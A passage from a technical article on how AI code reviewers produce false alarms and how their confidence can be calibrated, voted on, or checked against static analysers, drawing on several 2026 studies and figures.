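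The method assumes that files which have needed many fixes will need more. *What's the problem?* (2011), a repost of Google's announcement, explains why the company preferred this to measuring how complicated the code is. Some code is complicated because its task is difficult, yet it works perfectly well. Past fixes show where the trouble has been. Earlier research had also found that counting the bug-fixing changes to each file worked almost as well as some much more demanding methods.

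Peters (2013), in a review of the paper, describes how the trial developed. The researchers first showed volunteers at Google the results of two methods. One was the simple count, and the other, FixCache, keeps a list of files that it predicts will have bugs. From talking to developers, the researchers drew up three requirements:

- The developer should be able to act on the warning.
- The reason for it should be obvious, so that the developer doesn't take it for a false positive.
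- It should favour files that are causing problems now over those that caused them long ago.

Lewis and colleagues then built an improved version of the simple count that met the second and third requirements but not the first. Google deployed it, but developers' behaviour did not change significantly. The researchers thought this was because the tool gave developers nothing to act on.

The predictions were probably not the problem. One of the researchers later recalled that the simple count had done "pretty well" at finding bad code when developers judged its results (quoted in Boyter, 2015). So developers could agree that a file was troublesome and still do nothing differently.

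A developer editing a marked file learns that bugs are more likely there than elsewhere, which they may already know if they have worked on it. They can read the change more carefully, but they don't know what to look for. The mark also stays when the change is good, because one good change doesn't erase the file's history. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* similarly objects that predictions about whole files still leave developers to spend considerable time finding the functions or lines that need attention. The paper instead predicts which changes are risky, so that developers can examine them while the work is fresh in their minds. The Tricorder team later ruled out fault predictions based on location, since developers wouldn't know how to fix the problem.

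If an AI reviewer wrote only that the kernel patch "may contain a concurrency bug", its comment would be little better than Google's mark. An equally unsure reviewer could name the line that reads the object, explain how another task could delete the object first, and ask whether every caller holds a reference. The patch's author can answer that question. The trial is therefore better evidence against vague comments than against uncertain ones, and it doesn't show how developers respond to a specific concern that is probably wrong. Some developers may also have read the marked files more carefully without the researchers being able to detect it.

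The researcher Boyter quotes thought bug prediction was more promising for automated uses, such as choosing which tests to run first. An AI reviewer could likewise use a vague suspicion to decide which code to examine more closely, without reporting it.

A recent trial at Meta shows that developers do respond to a general warning if they are given something to do about it. Meta uses a language model to estimate how likely each code change is to cause a serious failure. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek et al., 2026) reports a five-week randomised trial on 15,794 changes with scores in the riskiest 5%. About half went through the usual review. For the others, the system added a recommended reviewer, and developers had to get an expert's approval, add a safe way to switch the new code off if it failed, or give a reason for merging without doing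 either.

Reviewers of the second group left 6% more comments, and authors abandoned 13% more changes. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by almost 10% in relative terms. The average time from submission to merging rose by only 0.45%.

Meta tested the whole procedure, so the trial doesn't show how much the score contributed. Adding an expert reviewer to randomly chosen changes would probably produce more comments too. The final risk scores came from the same model that flagged the changes, and the trial didn't measure whether failures decreased. But unlike Google's developers in 2013, Meta's developers knew what they could do about the warning, even though it didn't identify a bug.

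### The cry-wolf effect

In the field, the effect of false alarms is hard to separate from the effects of timing and wording. Psychologists can separate them in the laboratory, where they control how many alarms are false. They call the tendency to respond less after false alarms the cry-wolf effect.

In the 1990s, the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues gave people a task and interrupted them with alarms. For different groups, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten participants responded at roughly the same rate, so those who got 25% true alarms answered about a quarter of all alarms. The rest answered nearly all or nearly none. Most participants therefore responded in proportion to the alarms' reliability, whereas Axelsson expected a security officer to ignore every alarm from an unreliable detector.

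Answering alarms at the same rate as they turn out to be true is called probability matching, and it is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 75% of alarms are true, and answering a true alarm is worth as much as ignoring a false one. A person who answers a random 75% of them makes the right choice 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, while a person who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time.

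An unreliable aid can also do harm when people trust it. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of earlier experiments on diagnostic aids that sometimes make mistakes. They estimated that people did worse with an aid than without one when it was less than about 70% reliable. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75%, and notes that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid when they would do better to ignore it. In code review, an author who trusts a false warning might change code that was already right.

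It would be easy to conclude that an AI reviewer with a precision below 70% is worse than none. But reliability in this research means something different from precision. The 75% corresponds to a sensitivity, written *d′*, of 1.35. This measures how well a detector separates faulty cases from sound ones:

*d′* = *z*(share of faulty cases flagged) − *z*(share of sound cases flagged)

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A detector that flags 75% of faulty cases and 25% of sound ones classifies 75% of each kind correctly, and its *d′* is 0.67 + 0.67, or about 1.35.

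The reviewer in the 1,000-function example catches 80% of the defective functions and flags 5% of the sound ones, so its *d′* is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. It makes the right call on 947 of the 1,000 functions, though a reviewer that never commented would be right about 980. By this standard it is far above the threshold, yet three quarters of its reports are false. The laboratory threshold doesn't account for how rare the defects are, so it can't serve as a minimum precision for code review.

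People can also underuse a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants used an aid with a *d′* of 3, which is right about 93% of the time if it is equally accurate when a signal is present and when it is absent. The aid gave a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty. Participants gained much less from it than they could have, and they combined its judgements with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs. So developers may not give an AI reviewer's warnings the right weight, even when it states its confidence.

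### How fewer reports can lead to more fixes

Suppose that developers, like most of Bliss's participants, act on a share of reports equal to the precision, and are no more likely to act on a true report than on a false one. The reviewer in the 1,000-function example makes 16 true reports and 49 false ones, a precision of about 25%. Developers would then act on about a quarter of the 16 true reports and fix about 4 defects.

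Now take a stricter reviewer that makes 10 true reports and 5 false ones. Its precision is 67%, so developers fix about 6.7 of the 10 defects:

| Reviewer | Reports | Precision | False reports acted on | Defects fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | 25% | 12.1 | 3.9 |
| Stricter | 15 | 67% | 3.3 | 6.7 |

The stricter reviewer finds six fewer defects, but developers fix almost three more and waste less effort on false reports. With *T* true reports and *F* false ones, the number of defects fixed is

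*T* × *T* / (*T* + *F*) = *T*² / (*T* + *F*)

Under this formula, one more report increases the number of fixes only if its chance of being right is more than about half the current precision. For the stricter reviewer, that threshold is about 33%. The 50 reports it leaves out contain 6 real defects, so they have a 12% chance of being right on average, and adding them would reduce the number of fixes.

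Leaving out only some of the weak reports achieves little. If the original reviewer dropped 25 of the 50, including 3 of the 6 true ones, developers would fix about 4.2 defects instead of 3.9. Most of the gain comes from removing the last of the weak reports, so a team that trims its AI reviewer's comments slightly may see no improvement and wrongly conclude that precision doesn't matter.

The weakest part of the assumption is that developers can't tell true reports from false ones. A review comment includes an explanation, which developers can check against the code. If they acted on more than 42% of the original reviewer's true reports, they would fix more defects than with the stricter reviewer. That rate is plausible for a wrong variable name, which they can confirm at a glance, but less so for the use-after-free, which takes much longer to check.

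The share of warnings that developers act on may also fall faster than precision. If Coverity's engineers are right that problems start at 30% false positives, developers may start ignoring even the stricter reviewer, which has a rate of 33%.

Individual developers judge a reviewer by the handful of comments they see, not by its overall precision. If each of the original reviewer's reports independently has a 75% chance of being false, about 42% of developers will find that their first three are all false, compared with about 4% for the stricter reviewer. Coverity found that a few false reports at the start could discredit a whole tool, so two in five developers might stop trusting the original reviewer almost immediately.

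Precision is only one influence on how developers respond to warnings. Fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false positives, so if precision alone determined the response, developers would have acted on at least 80% of them. They fixed over 70% of the reports they saw during code review, which is fairly close, but almost none of those on the overnight list.

Finally, the example counts every defect as equally important. One of the six defects the stricter reviewer leaves out might be a use-after-free that lets an attacker take over the machine, and fixing three additional misleading log messages would not make up for missing it.

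## Where an AI reviewer's suspicion comes from and how sure it is

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and picks one of the more likely ones. An AI reviewer writes its comments this way, so they depend on what the model has just read and on what tended to follow similar code in its training data.

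Programmers have written many bug reports about code that reads a shared object after releasing its lock, so a comment on the kernel patch is likely to mention a use-after-free. Once the model has written that the code contains one, it will most likely go on to explain how another task could delete the object. The explanation can be fluent and correct about use-after-free bugs in general, but contain nothing about whether this function's callers hold references. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, which may reveal this gap, but reasoning alone can't fill it because the answer is in files the model hasn't read.

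### What the model gets to read

Cursor's *AI code review*, a guide from the maker of an AI code editor, contrasts two kinds of reviewer. One gets only the changed lines, and tends to restate the patch, criticize names and miss breakage elsewhere. The other also gets the rest of the repository, the tests, recent changes and the team's rules. Cursor sells the second kind, but the extra context clearly matters for the kernel patch, where everything depends on the callers.

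A large repository doesn't fit into a model's input, so only some of its files can be included. A keyword search can choose them before the review, or the model can search and open files itself, as an "agent". Either way, a search for the function's name would find most of the callers in the kernel example, but it would miss any code that calls the function through a stored pointer. Such calls are common in the Linux kernel.

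Some reviewers also go over the same change several times. The passes can have different jobs, like the stages of the Linux reviewer Sashiko, or they can repeat the same job to see which concerns come up again.

### False alarms on correct code

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tests how often models report faults in correct code. It uses more than 700 short programming tasks from three public benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs), each paired with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models read the task description and one of the programs, then answered whether the program did what the description required, without running any tests.

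Each model worked with three prompts. The shortest asked only for a yes or no. The second also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no. These are the results for MBPP, the largest of the benchmarks:

| Model | Correct programs rejected: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Buggy programs accepted: verdict only | With explanation and fix |
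|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 3.7% | near 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% | 10.3% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% | 5.3% | 4.3% |

(Jin and Chen call a rejected correct program a false negative, because they count "correct" as the positive answer. For a reviewer that reports defects, it is a false alarm.)

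The longest prompt caused more false alarms than the shortest for every model on every benchmark. GPT-4o changed the most. On MBPP, it rejected 184 correct programs with the shortest prompt and 451 with the longest, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none. That is about 14 extra false alarms for each extra bug caught. Half the programs in this test were buggy. If only 20 functions in 1,000 were defective, as in the earlier example, the same rates would give a precision of about 5% with the shortest prompt and 2% with the longest.

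Jin and Chen suggest that the longer prompts make models audit the code more deeply. That is doubtful, because the prompts asked for the verdict first, so the model wrote "no" before any of the explanation. More likely, the instructions about what to do after a "no" made "no" a likelier answer. Claude's results on MBPP fit this. Its *d′*, the measure of sensitivity from the alarm research, works out at about 1.3 with both the shortest and the longest prompt. With the longest prompt, Claude was a little stricter but no better at telling the two kinds of program apart.

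Jin and Chen also sorted the 4,190 explanations that came with false alarms. Of these, 48% were claims that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example of an input that would fail. Another 14% were based on a requirement that the description didn't contain, 13% were claims of a boundary mistake, such as "<" where the code needed "≤", and 12% were based on a misreading of the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Programmers often make boundary mistakes, and Jin and Chen think the models may treat this as proof that a particular program contains one. The use-after-free suspicion has the same weakness.

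Models that correctly rejected buggy programs often misdiagnosed the bug. Under the longest prompt, their explanations named the right type of bug in only 38–75% of these cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The explanations matched the symptom at least 91% of the time, but symptoms are easy to match when they come from a short list of categories such as "incorrect output". The code's author may therefore receive a correct warning and still look for the wrong bug first.

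Jin and Chen tried overturning a model's rejections by running the original program and the model's proposed fix on tests. This cut false alarms on MBPP from 69% to 29%, averaged over the five models. But they used the benchmark's own tests, which the correct programs pass almost by definition, and a real pull request doesn't come with tests like these.

Current false-alarm rates are probably well below those in the table. All five models are more than a year old, and some task descriptions are ambiguous, so a rejection could be reasonable. The six reviewers in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* raised far fewer false alarms. Their rates also varied with the prompt, so rewording a reviewer's instructions is likely to change how many it raises.

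### Measuring calibration

Suppose the reviewer gives the use-after-free a confidence of 70%. A reviewer is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it makes at that level are right. The team looks up 100 past claims to which the reviewer gave 70%, and finds that only 30 were real defects. (These numbers are illustrative.)

The usual measure of such a gap is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the claims into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of claims that were right:

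ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |share right in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|

Here *n*_b is the number of claims in bin *b* and *N* is the total. A perfectly calibrated reviewer scores 0. If the reviewer had made only the 100 claims at 70%, its ECE would be |0.30 − 0.70| = 0.40.

The Brier score skips the bins and takes the average squared distance between each confidence and the outcome:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*_i − *y*_i)²

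where *p*_i is the confidence in claim *i*, and *y*_i is 1 if the claim was right and 0 if it was wrong. Each of the 30 correct claims contributes (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each of the 70 wrong ones contributes 0.7² = 0.49, so the average is 0.37. Lower is better.

A low ECE can be misleading. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, a model can push its ECE towards zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. If the earlier reviewer, which was right in 16 of its 65 reports, gave them all 25%, its ECE would be almost zero, but the scores wouldn't help a developer decide which to read first. A better reviewer might give 67% to 15 reports, of which 10 are right, and 12% to the other 50, of which 6 are right. Its ECE is also about zero, but its Brier score is 0.13, compared with 0.19 for the reviewer that always gives 25%.

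A third measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidence numbers, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the example, the reviewer that always gives 25% scores 0.5, and the better one scores about 0.76.

### Token probabilities

The model computes token probabilities anyway, so they are a cheap source of confidence scores, at least when the company running the model reveals them. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, describe several ways to combine them. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole text, but this would penalise long comments, so people take the *T*-th root for a text of *T* tokens:

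score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_T)^(1/*T*)

Developers can score a model's confidence by taking the geometric mean of its token probabilities, their ordinary average or the lowest single probability. For four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, these scores are 0.62, 0.73 and 0.2, respectively.

According to Lin and colleagues, *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess and colleagues, 2025) tested the first two kinds of score. After a simple correction based on past outcomes, the scores worked well enough for writing functions and completing lines, but not for repairing bugs. Lin and colleagues suspected that averaging was the problem, because a repair mostly copies existing code and its correctness depends on one or two tokens. They compared scores across 14 models on bug repair, security repair and edits that respond to review comments. The lowest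 single probability did best throughout.

A review comment is harder to score this way because it may not have a deciding token. The model could split its probability between "freed", "released" and "deleted", which would lower the score without making the claim less likely to be true. Stock phrases such as "may lead to a use-after-free" raise the score, because they are predictable whether or not the bug exists.

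A model can assign high probability to code that is wrong or insecure. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested programs that models wrote for 100 security-sensitive Python tasks. For GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, confidence from token probabilities averaged more than 90%, but only 12–17% of the programs worked and withstood the attacks in the tests. The expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.8.

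### Asking the model for a number

A reviewer can ask the model how likely it is that a claim is right. This works with any model and produces a separate number for each claim. Siddiq and colleagues asked their models, in a separate request, for the probability that the code they had just written was secure. The answers were better calibrated than the token probabilities, with an ECE of about 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Almost all of the error was overconfidence. When the models fixed vulnerabilities in real repositories, with up to 50,000 tokens of related code as context, the ECE rose to around 0.7 for all three.

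The scoring exaggerates the overconfidence on the short tasks. The prompt told the model to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but Siddiq and colleagues counted any program that failed those tests as insecure, so a model could answer the question correctly and still be marked wrong.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a setting closer to code review. Agents wrote patches for 100 difficult tasks, which on average required changing 107 lines across four files. Other agents running on the same model then reviewed the patches and estimated the probability that each was correct. They could read and search the whole repository but could not run code. In a second version, the prompt told the reviewing agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

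| Model | Patches that were correct | Average estimate, ordinary prompt | Average estimate, bug-finding prompt | AUROC, ordinary prompt | AUROC, bug-finding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | about 61% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | about 62% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | about 47% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

With the ordinary prompt, the estimates were far too high and barely separated good patches from bad ones. Access to the whole repository didn't prevent this.

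The bug-finding prompt could lead an agent to check the relevant code. One incorrect patch added a field to the list of data that a program fetches. With the ordinary prompt, the reviewing agent found the change plausible and estimated an 85% chance that the patch was correct. With the bug-finding prompt, the agent also read the code that assembles the program's output, saw that this code would leave the field out, and lowered its estimate to 25%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad patches by about the same amount. For the other two models, estimates fell more for the bad patches, but with only 100 tasks this could be chance.

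These models were too trusting, whereas Jin and Chen's were too suspicious. Jin and Chen used short programs, half of them correct, while Kaddour and colleagues used large patches that mostly failed. Overconfidence also means something different in each study. A reviewer that gives a patch a 73% chance of being correct when the truth is 35% underestimates the chance of a defect. So a team can't assume from published studies that its reviewer's confidence in a defect is too high or too low, and has to compare the reviewer's claims with actual outcomes.

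### Recalibrating on past outcomes

Recalibration turns a raw score into the rate at which similar claims have been right. The simplest method, histogram binning, groups past claims by score range and uses each group's success rate. In the illustrative example, the model gives the use-after-free 70%, but only 30% of past claims at that level were right, so the calibrated confidence is 30%. If the reviewer had given all 100 past claims 30%, its Brier score would have been 0.21 instead of 0.37, and its ECE would have been zero.

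Neither the severity of the suspected bug nor the evidence for it has changed. The reviewer has still read only four lines of code and none of the callers.

Success rates from small samples are unreliable. If 30 of 100 past claims were right, the true rate is probably between about 20% and 40%. If 3 of 10 were right, it could be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. A team with few past claims can use Platt scaling instead, which fits a smooth curve through all of the scores at once:

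calibrated confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

Here *s* is the raw score, and the method fits *a* and *b* to past outcomes. Because it estimates only two numbers, it is less likely than binning to fit random noise.

A single calibration curve may not suit every kind of claim. Lin and colleagues grouped similar code edits and fitted a separate curve to each group, which improved calibration, most of all for edits that respond to review comments. Claims that a reviewer makes with 70% confidence might likewise be right at different rates for missing checks and concurrency bugs. But use-after-free claims are rare, so a team might need a long time to collect enough of them to calculate a separate rate.

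Past outcomes also go out of date. GPT-4o's false alarms on MBPP rose from 36% to 88% when only the prompt changed, so a success rate measured with one prompt is a poor guide to claims made with another. Changing the model creates the same problem. Somebody also has to check which past claims were right, because a comment that the code's author ignored may still have been correct.

Platt scaling can't make a reviewer better at telling real defects from false alarms. If *a* is positive, the curve always rises, so the claims keep the same order and the AUROC doesn't change. Kaddour and colleagues found that Platt scaling reduced the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUROC was only 0.58, so the recalibrated estimates must mostly have been close to 35%, whatever the patch. Those estimates accurately reflect how often the patches worked overall, but they are almost no help in deciding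 which patch to check.

It can even do harm when the original scores are good. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *When to Answer and When to Defer*, tested recalibration on two small models that classify code as defective or not:

| Method | ECE, DeepSeek-Coder 7B | ECE, Qwen-Coder 7B | Brier, DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Brier, Qwen-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.130 | 0.137 |
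| Platt scaling | 0.056 | 0.050 | 0.134 | 0.140 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.130 | 0.137 |
| Separate estimator | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.098 | 0.089 |

Platt scaling roughly doubled the ECE of both models. Isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases instead of a smooth curve, lowered the ECE but did not change the Brier score. Rathnasuriya and Yang's own method trains a small separate estimator on the model's raw outputs, before the model turns them into probabilities. It improved the Brier score by much more than better calibration alone could explain, so the raw outputs probably contained information about correctness that was missing from the final probability.

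Both models were already well calibrated, unlike Siddiq's and Kaddour's, but they had a much simpler job. They chose between fixed labels and didn't have to describe or locate a defect. Rathnasuriya and Yang also compared 16 measures of uncertainty on defect prediction, vulnerability detection and code generation, and none worked reliably on all three.

### Voting, and how Bugbot used it

A model's output varies from run to run, so a reviewer can also examine a change several times and count how often each concern comes up. An early version of Bugbot, Cursor's pull request reviewer, worked this way, according to a company description quoted in a user's post on Cursor's forum, *Bug bot efficiency*. Bugbot made eight passes over each change in parallel, randomly shuffling the parts of the diff for each pass. It then grouped similar bugs, dropped those that only one pass had found, and merged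 each remaining group into one description. Finally, it removed unwanted categories such as compiler warnings, used a second model to check for false positives, and left out bugs it had already posted.

Changing the order of the diff between passes makes them less alike, because a model may overlook something in the middle of a long diff that it would catch at the start. Cursor called the next step majority voting, but the rule dropped only bugs found in a single pass. Two of the eight passes were enough to keep a bug, while a strict majority would require five.

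The difference is large for defects that are hard to find. If each pass independently has the same chance of finding a real defect, the results over eight passes are:

| Chance of finding it in one pass | Found in no pass | Found in exactly one | Found in two or more | Found in five or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 38% | 19% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 6% | 20% | 74% | 6% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 3% | 96% | 36% |

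If a single pass finds a defect 10% of the time, that defect is twice as likely to turn up in exactly one pass as in two or more. Bugbot's rule would therefore discard it more often than keep it, and a strict-majority rule would almost never keep it. Defects this hard to find may well be the ones a team most wants to hear about. Cloudflare reports that its own bug-finding prompt tended to find simpler, less subtle bugs, and voting would skew the results further toward them.

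Voting is good at removing random slips, such as one pass misreading a variable name, but it doesn't remove a mistake that every pass makes for the same reason. If all eight passes see the kernel patch without its callers, all eight may report a use-after-free because the same four lines resemble the same known bugs. A unanimous vote would then show only that the resemblance is strong.

Using different models doesn't guarantee independent votes either. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents based on their three models to predict, before work began, whether an attempt at each task would succeed. All three gave the same answer for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared answers were right. When the agents were told to look for problems, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared answers were right. The agents were forecasting success, not reporting particular bugs, but the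 results show that three models can share a bias. In Jin and Chen's study, too, the same four kinds of mistaken explanation were the most common for all five models.

For "sampling-based consistency", Siddiq and colleagues generated 20 programs for each task, tested them all, and used the share that passed as the confidence. The near-zero expected calibration error (ECE) they report doesn't support voting, because the confidence came from the test results themselves, which a reviewer looking at a new pull request doesn't have.

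A concern that appears in only one of eight runs may still be real, because that run may have checked something the others didn't. Suppose one run on the kernel patch opens the callers' files and finds a caller that holds no reference, while the other seven read only the diff and report nothing. That single report is based on much better evidence than eight reports from the diff alone would be. Something similar can happen between successive reviews. By default, Bugbot reviews the whole pull request again after every update, and Cursor (2026) acknowledges that Bugbot may then flag code it had already approved. A late flag can annoy the pull request's author, but the earlier approval is only weak evidence that the flag is wrong.

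A team could treat the number of votes like any other raw score by checking how often past concerns with one vote, two votes and so on were real. It would have to keep some one-vote concerns to do this. Eight passes cost roughly eight times as much as one, and the user who quoted Cursor's description considered that too expensive for their projects.

Cursor later replaced the fixed sequence of steps with an agent that decides which parts of a change to examine further. According to the forum summary *Building a better Bugbot*, Cursor wrote the earlier prompts to restrain the model and the new ones to push it to investigate anything suspicious. For the kernel patch, the agent would open the callers' files before deciding whether to comment.

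## Checking a suspicion before anyone sees it

An AI reviewer that suspects a use-after-free in the kernel patch can comment at once and leave the patch's author to trace the callers, or it can trace them itself first. It might settle the question by reading other files, running an analyser or writing a test. Repeating the same review or recalibrating its confidence score won't settle it, because neither adds facts about the code.

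These checks use computer time, which is much cheaper than a developer's time. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* reports a study at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, where staff estimated that inspecting one analyser warning takes about 10 minutes, or 20 if a second person checks the verdict. For each warning, the slowest language-model method in the study took under two minutes on average, and the most expensive cost 12 cents.

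### A ladder of evidence

The evidence for a suspicion can be a named location, a traced path to the fault, a stated triggering condition or a failing test. Each is a rung on a ladder, with stronger evidence than the one before. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, describe a bug in an Android sound driver that shows the differences. In simplified form, the code is:

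```
if (value > 16) return ERROR;
int n = value;
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = input[i];
```

The array `items` has 16 places, numbered 0 to 15, and `value` comes from a user's program. A reviewer can name the location by saying the last line may write past the end of the array. This concern looks wrong, because the first line rejects anything above 16.

A traced path shows that the kernel's sound system passes the user's number to the driver, which copies it into `n`, and that `n` controls how far `i` can go.

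The bug is triggered when `value` equals −(2³² − 17). This number is negative, so it passes the check. But `value` has 64 bits and `n` has only 32, so copying `value` into `n` keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which equal 17. The loop then writes to `items[16]`, one place past the end of the array. A failing test would give the driver this number and detect the bad write.

| Evidence | What the reviewer must do | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
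|---|---|---|---|
| Named location | Point to a line | A comment too vague to check | Whether anything can go wrong there |
| Traced path | Read the callers and the functions in between | A fault with no connection to its supposed cause | Whether the program can ever follow that path |
| Triggering condition | Work out exact values or the order of events | A path whose conditions contradict each other | Mistakes in the reviewer's reasoning |
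| Failing test | Build the code, write a test and run it | Mistakes about what the code does | Whether the test is right to expect something else |

A traced path can look convincing and still be impossible. In another warning that Li and colleagues examined, the path went through a branch that could never run because the build setting it depended on was off in that kernel.

It is also easier to confirm a bug than to dismiss one, because a single failing execution proves that the bug exists, while dismissing it means ruling out every such execution. For the kernel patch, one unsafe caller could be enough to confirm the suspicion, but to dismiss it the reviewer would have to find every caller and check that it is safe.

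### Filtering warnings at Tencent

The Tencent study, published in January 2026, tested whether language models could sort real warnings from false ones. Its dataset contains 433 warnings that the company's own analyser gave about its advertising software. Tencent's reviewers had found that 105 were real bugs and 328 were false alarms. The warnings concerned null pointers (which point to nothing), reading or writing outside an array, and division by zero.

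The researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Qwen-3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1 with six methods. Four of these differ only in the prompt. The other two also use static analysis. LLM4SA gives the model the analyser's report and the code around the suspected fault, including callers and called functions. LLM4PFA takes the conditions along the path to the fault and has the model work out whether the program could meet them all. The ranges below cover the four models:

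| Method | Accuracy | Real bugs kept (recall) | False alarms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.40–0.55 | 62–84% | 26–52% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.40–0.49 | 76–94% | 24–40% |
| Prompt with examples | 0.50–0.72 | 59–83% | 43–72% |
| Prompt describing the bug type | 0.53–0.67 | 54–87% | 52–65% |
| LLM4SA | 0.86–0.92 | 65–86% | 84–96% |
| LLM4PFA | 0.93–0.94 | 75–88% | 94–98% |

A filter that dismissed every warning, as one older system in the study did, would have an accuracy of 0.76, so 0.94 is less impressive than it sounds. Counting the warnings that remain is more informative. With Claude, LLM4PFA kept about 92 of the 105 real bugs and about 20 of the 328 false alarms. Precision rose from 24% to about 82%, but the filter dismissed about 13 real bugs.

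Tencent wanted a filter that kept at least 90% of the real bugs, but neither LLM4SA nor LLM4PFA achieved this with any model. Step-by-step prompting reached 90% with two models, but removed only about a quarter of the false alarms. The researchers conclude that a filter could replace one of Tencent's two rounds of human review, but not both.

The models' written explanations also helped the people who still checked warnings, reducing the average time to validate one from about 10 minutes to about 3. The researchers found that even partly inaccurate explanations helped. But an inaccurate explanation might also lead someone to the wrong verdict faster, so people may miss some bugs while saving time.

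The filter would probably do worse on the kernel patch. Most of the Tencent warnings involved short pieces of code, and none of the three bug types depends on timing. The warnings that every method got wrong were in functions about 96 lines longer than average. The dataset also contains an unusually high share of real bugs, because the researchers excluded many false alarms whose surrounding code was missing. With those included, more than 90% of the analyser's warnings were false. If LLM4PFA with Claude worked equally well on a dataset where 90% of warnings were false, its precision would be about 62%.

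### Leaving the decision to an analyser

Li and colleagues think a language model shouldn't decide whether to dismiss a warning. Their system, EVIDENT, uses a model to write a harness, a small program that sets up the suspect code so that a precise analyser can examine it. The analyser then works out all the values each variable could have. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if none of those values can cause the error.

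The harness can hide a bug if the model makes a wrong assumption when writing it. For the sound driver, a model might reasonably limit `value` to between 0 and 16, and the analyser would correctly find no fault in the harness. EVIDENT therefore requires the model to allow every number the variable's type can hold. It also checks that the harness reaches the suspected fault without skipping any of the path in the original warning.

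The researchers tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which were real bugs. They compared it with BugLens, an earlier filter based on language models, and with the coding agent Codex, which could search the whole kernel source. All of them used GPT-5.5:

| Method | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs removed (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
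| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
| Dismissing every warning | 160 | 40 | 80.0% |

The last row is simple arithmetic, and it shows why accuracy is a poor guide here. EVIDENT has the lowest accuracy but is the only method that missed no bugs, while the others missed between 27.5% and 45%. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision using the analyser's results, it missed four bugs and removed four fewer false alarms than the analyser had.

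EVIDENT took about 10 minutes and cost $0.50 per warning. Because the sample had only 40 bugs, its true rate of lost bugs could still be as high as about 7%. All but one of those bugs also came from the same detector. The warnings were about harmful input values, so EVIDENT as tested couldn't determine whether another task might delete the object in the kernel patch.

### Why wrong comments survive a second model

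A second model can also check each comment an AI reviewer writes. The benchmark *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tests how well models do this. It started with human review comments from ten popular open-source projects. Experts judged 764 of the comments correct and 65 wrong.

To get more wrong comments, the researchers altered 370 correct ones. They reversed a statement (changing "These imports are not used" to "These imports are used"), changed the name of a function or other piece of code, or moved the comment to a different place. The test set has 229 trustworthy comments and 130 untrustworthy ones. The models could search the repository and run commands before deciding:

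| Model | Trustworthy comments accepted | Untrustworthy comments caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 98.69% | 37.69% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.69% | 20.77% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.69% | 19.23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.69% | 11.54% |
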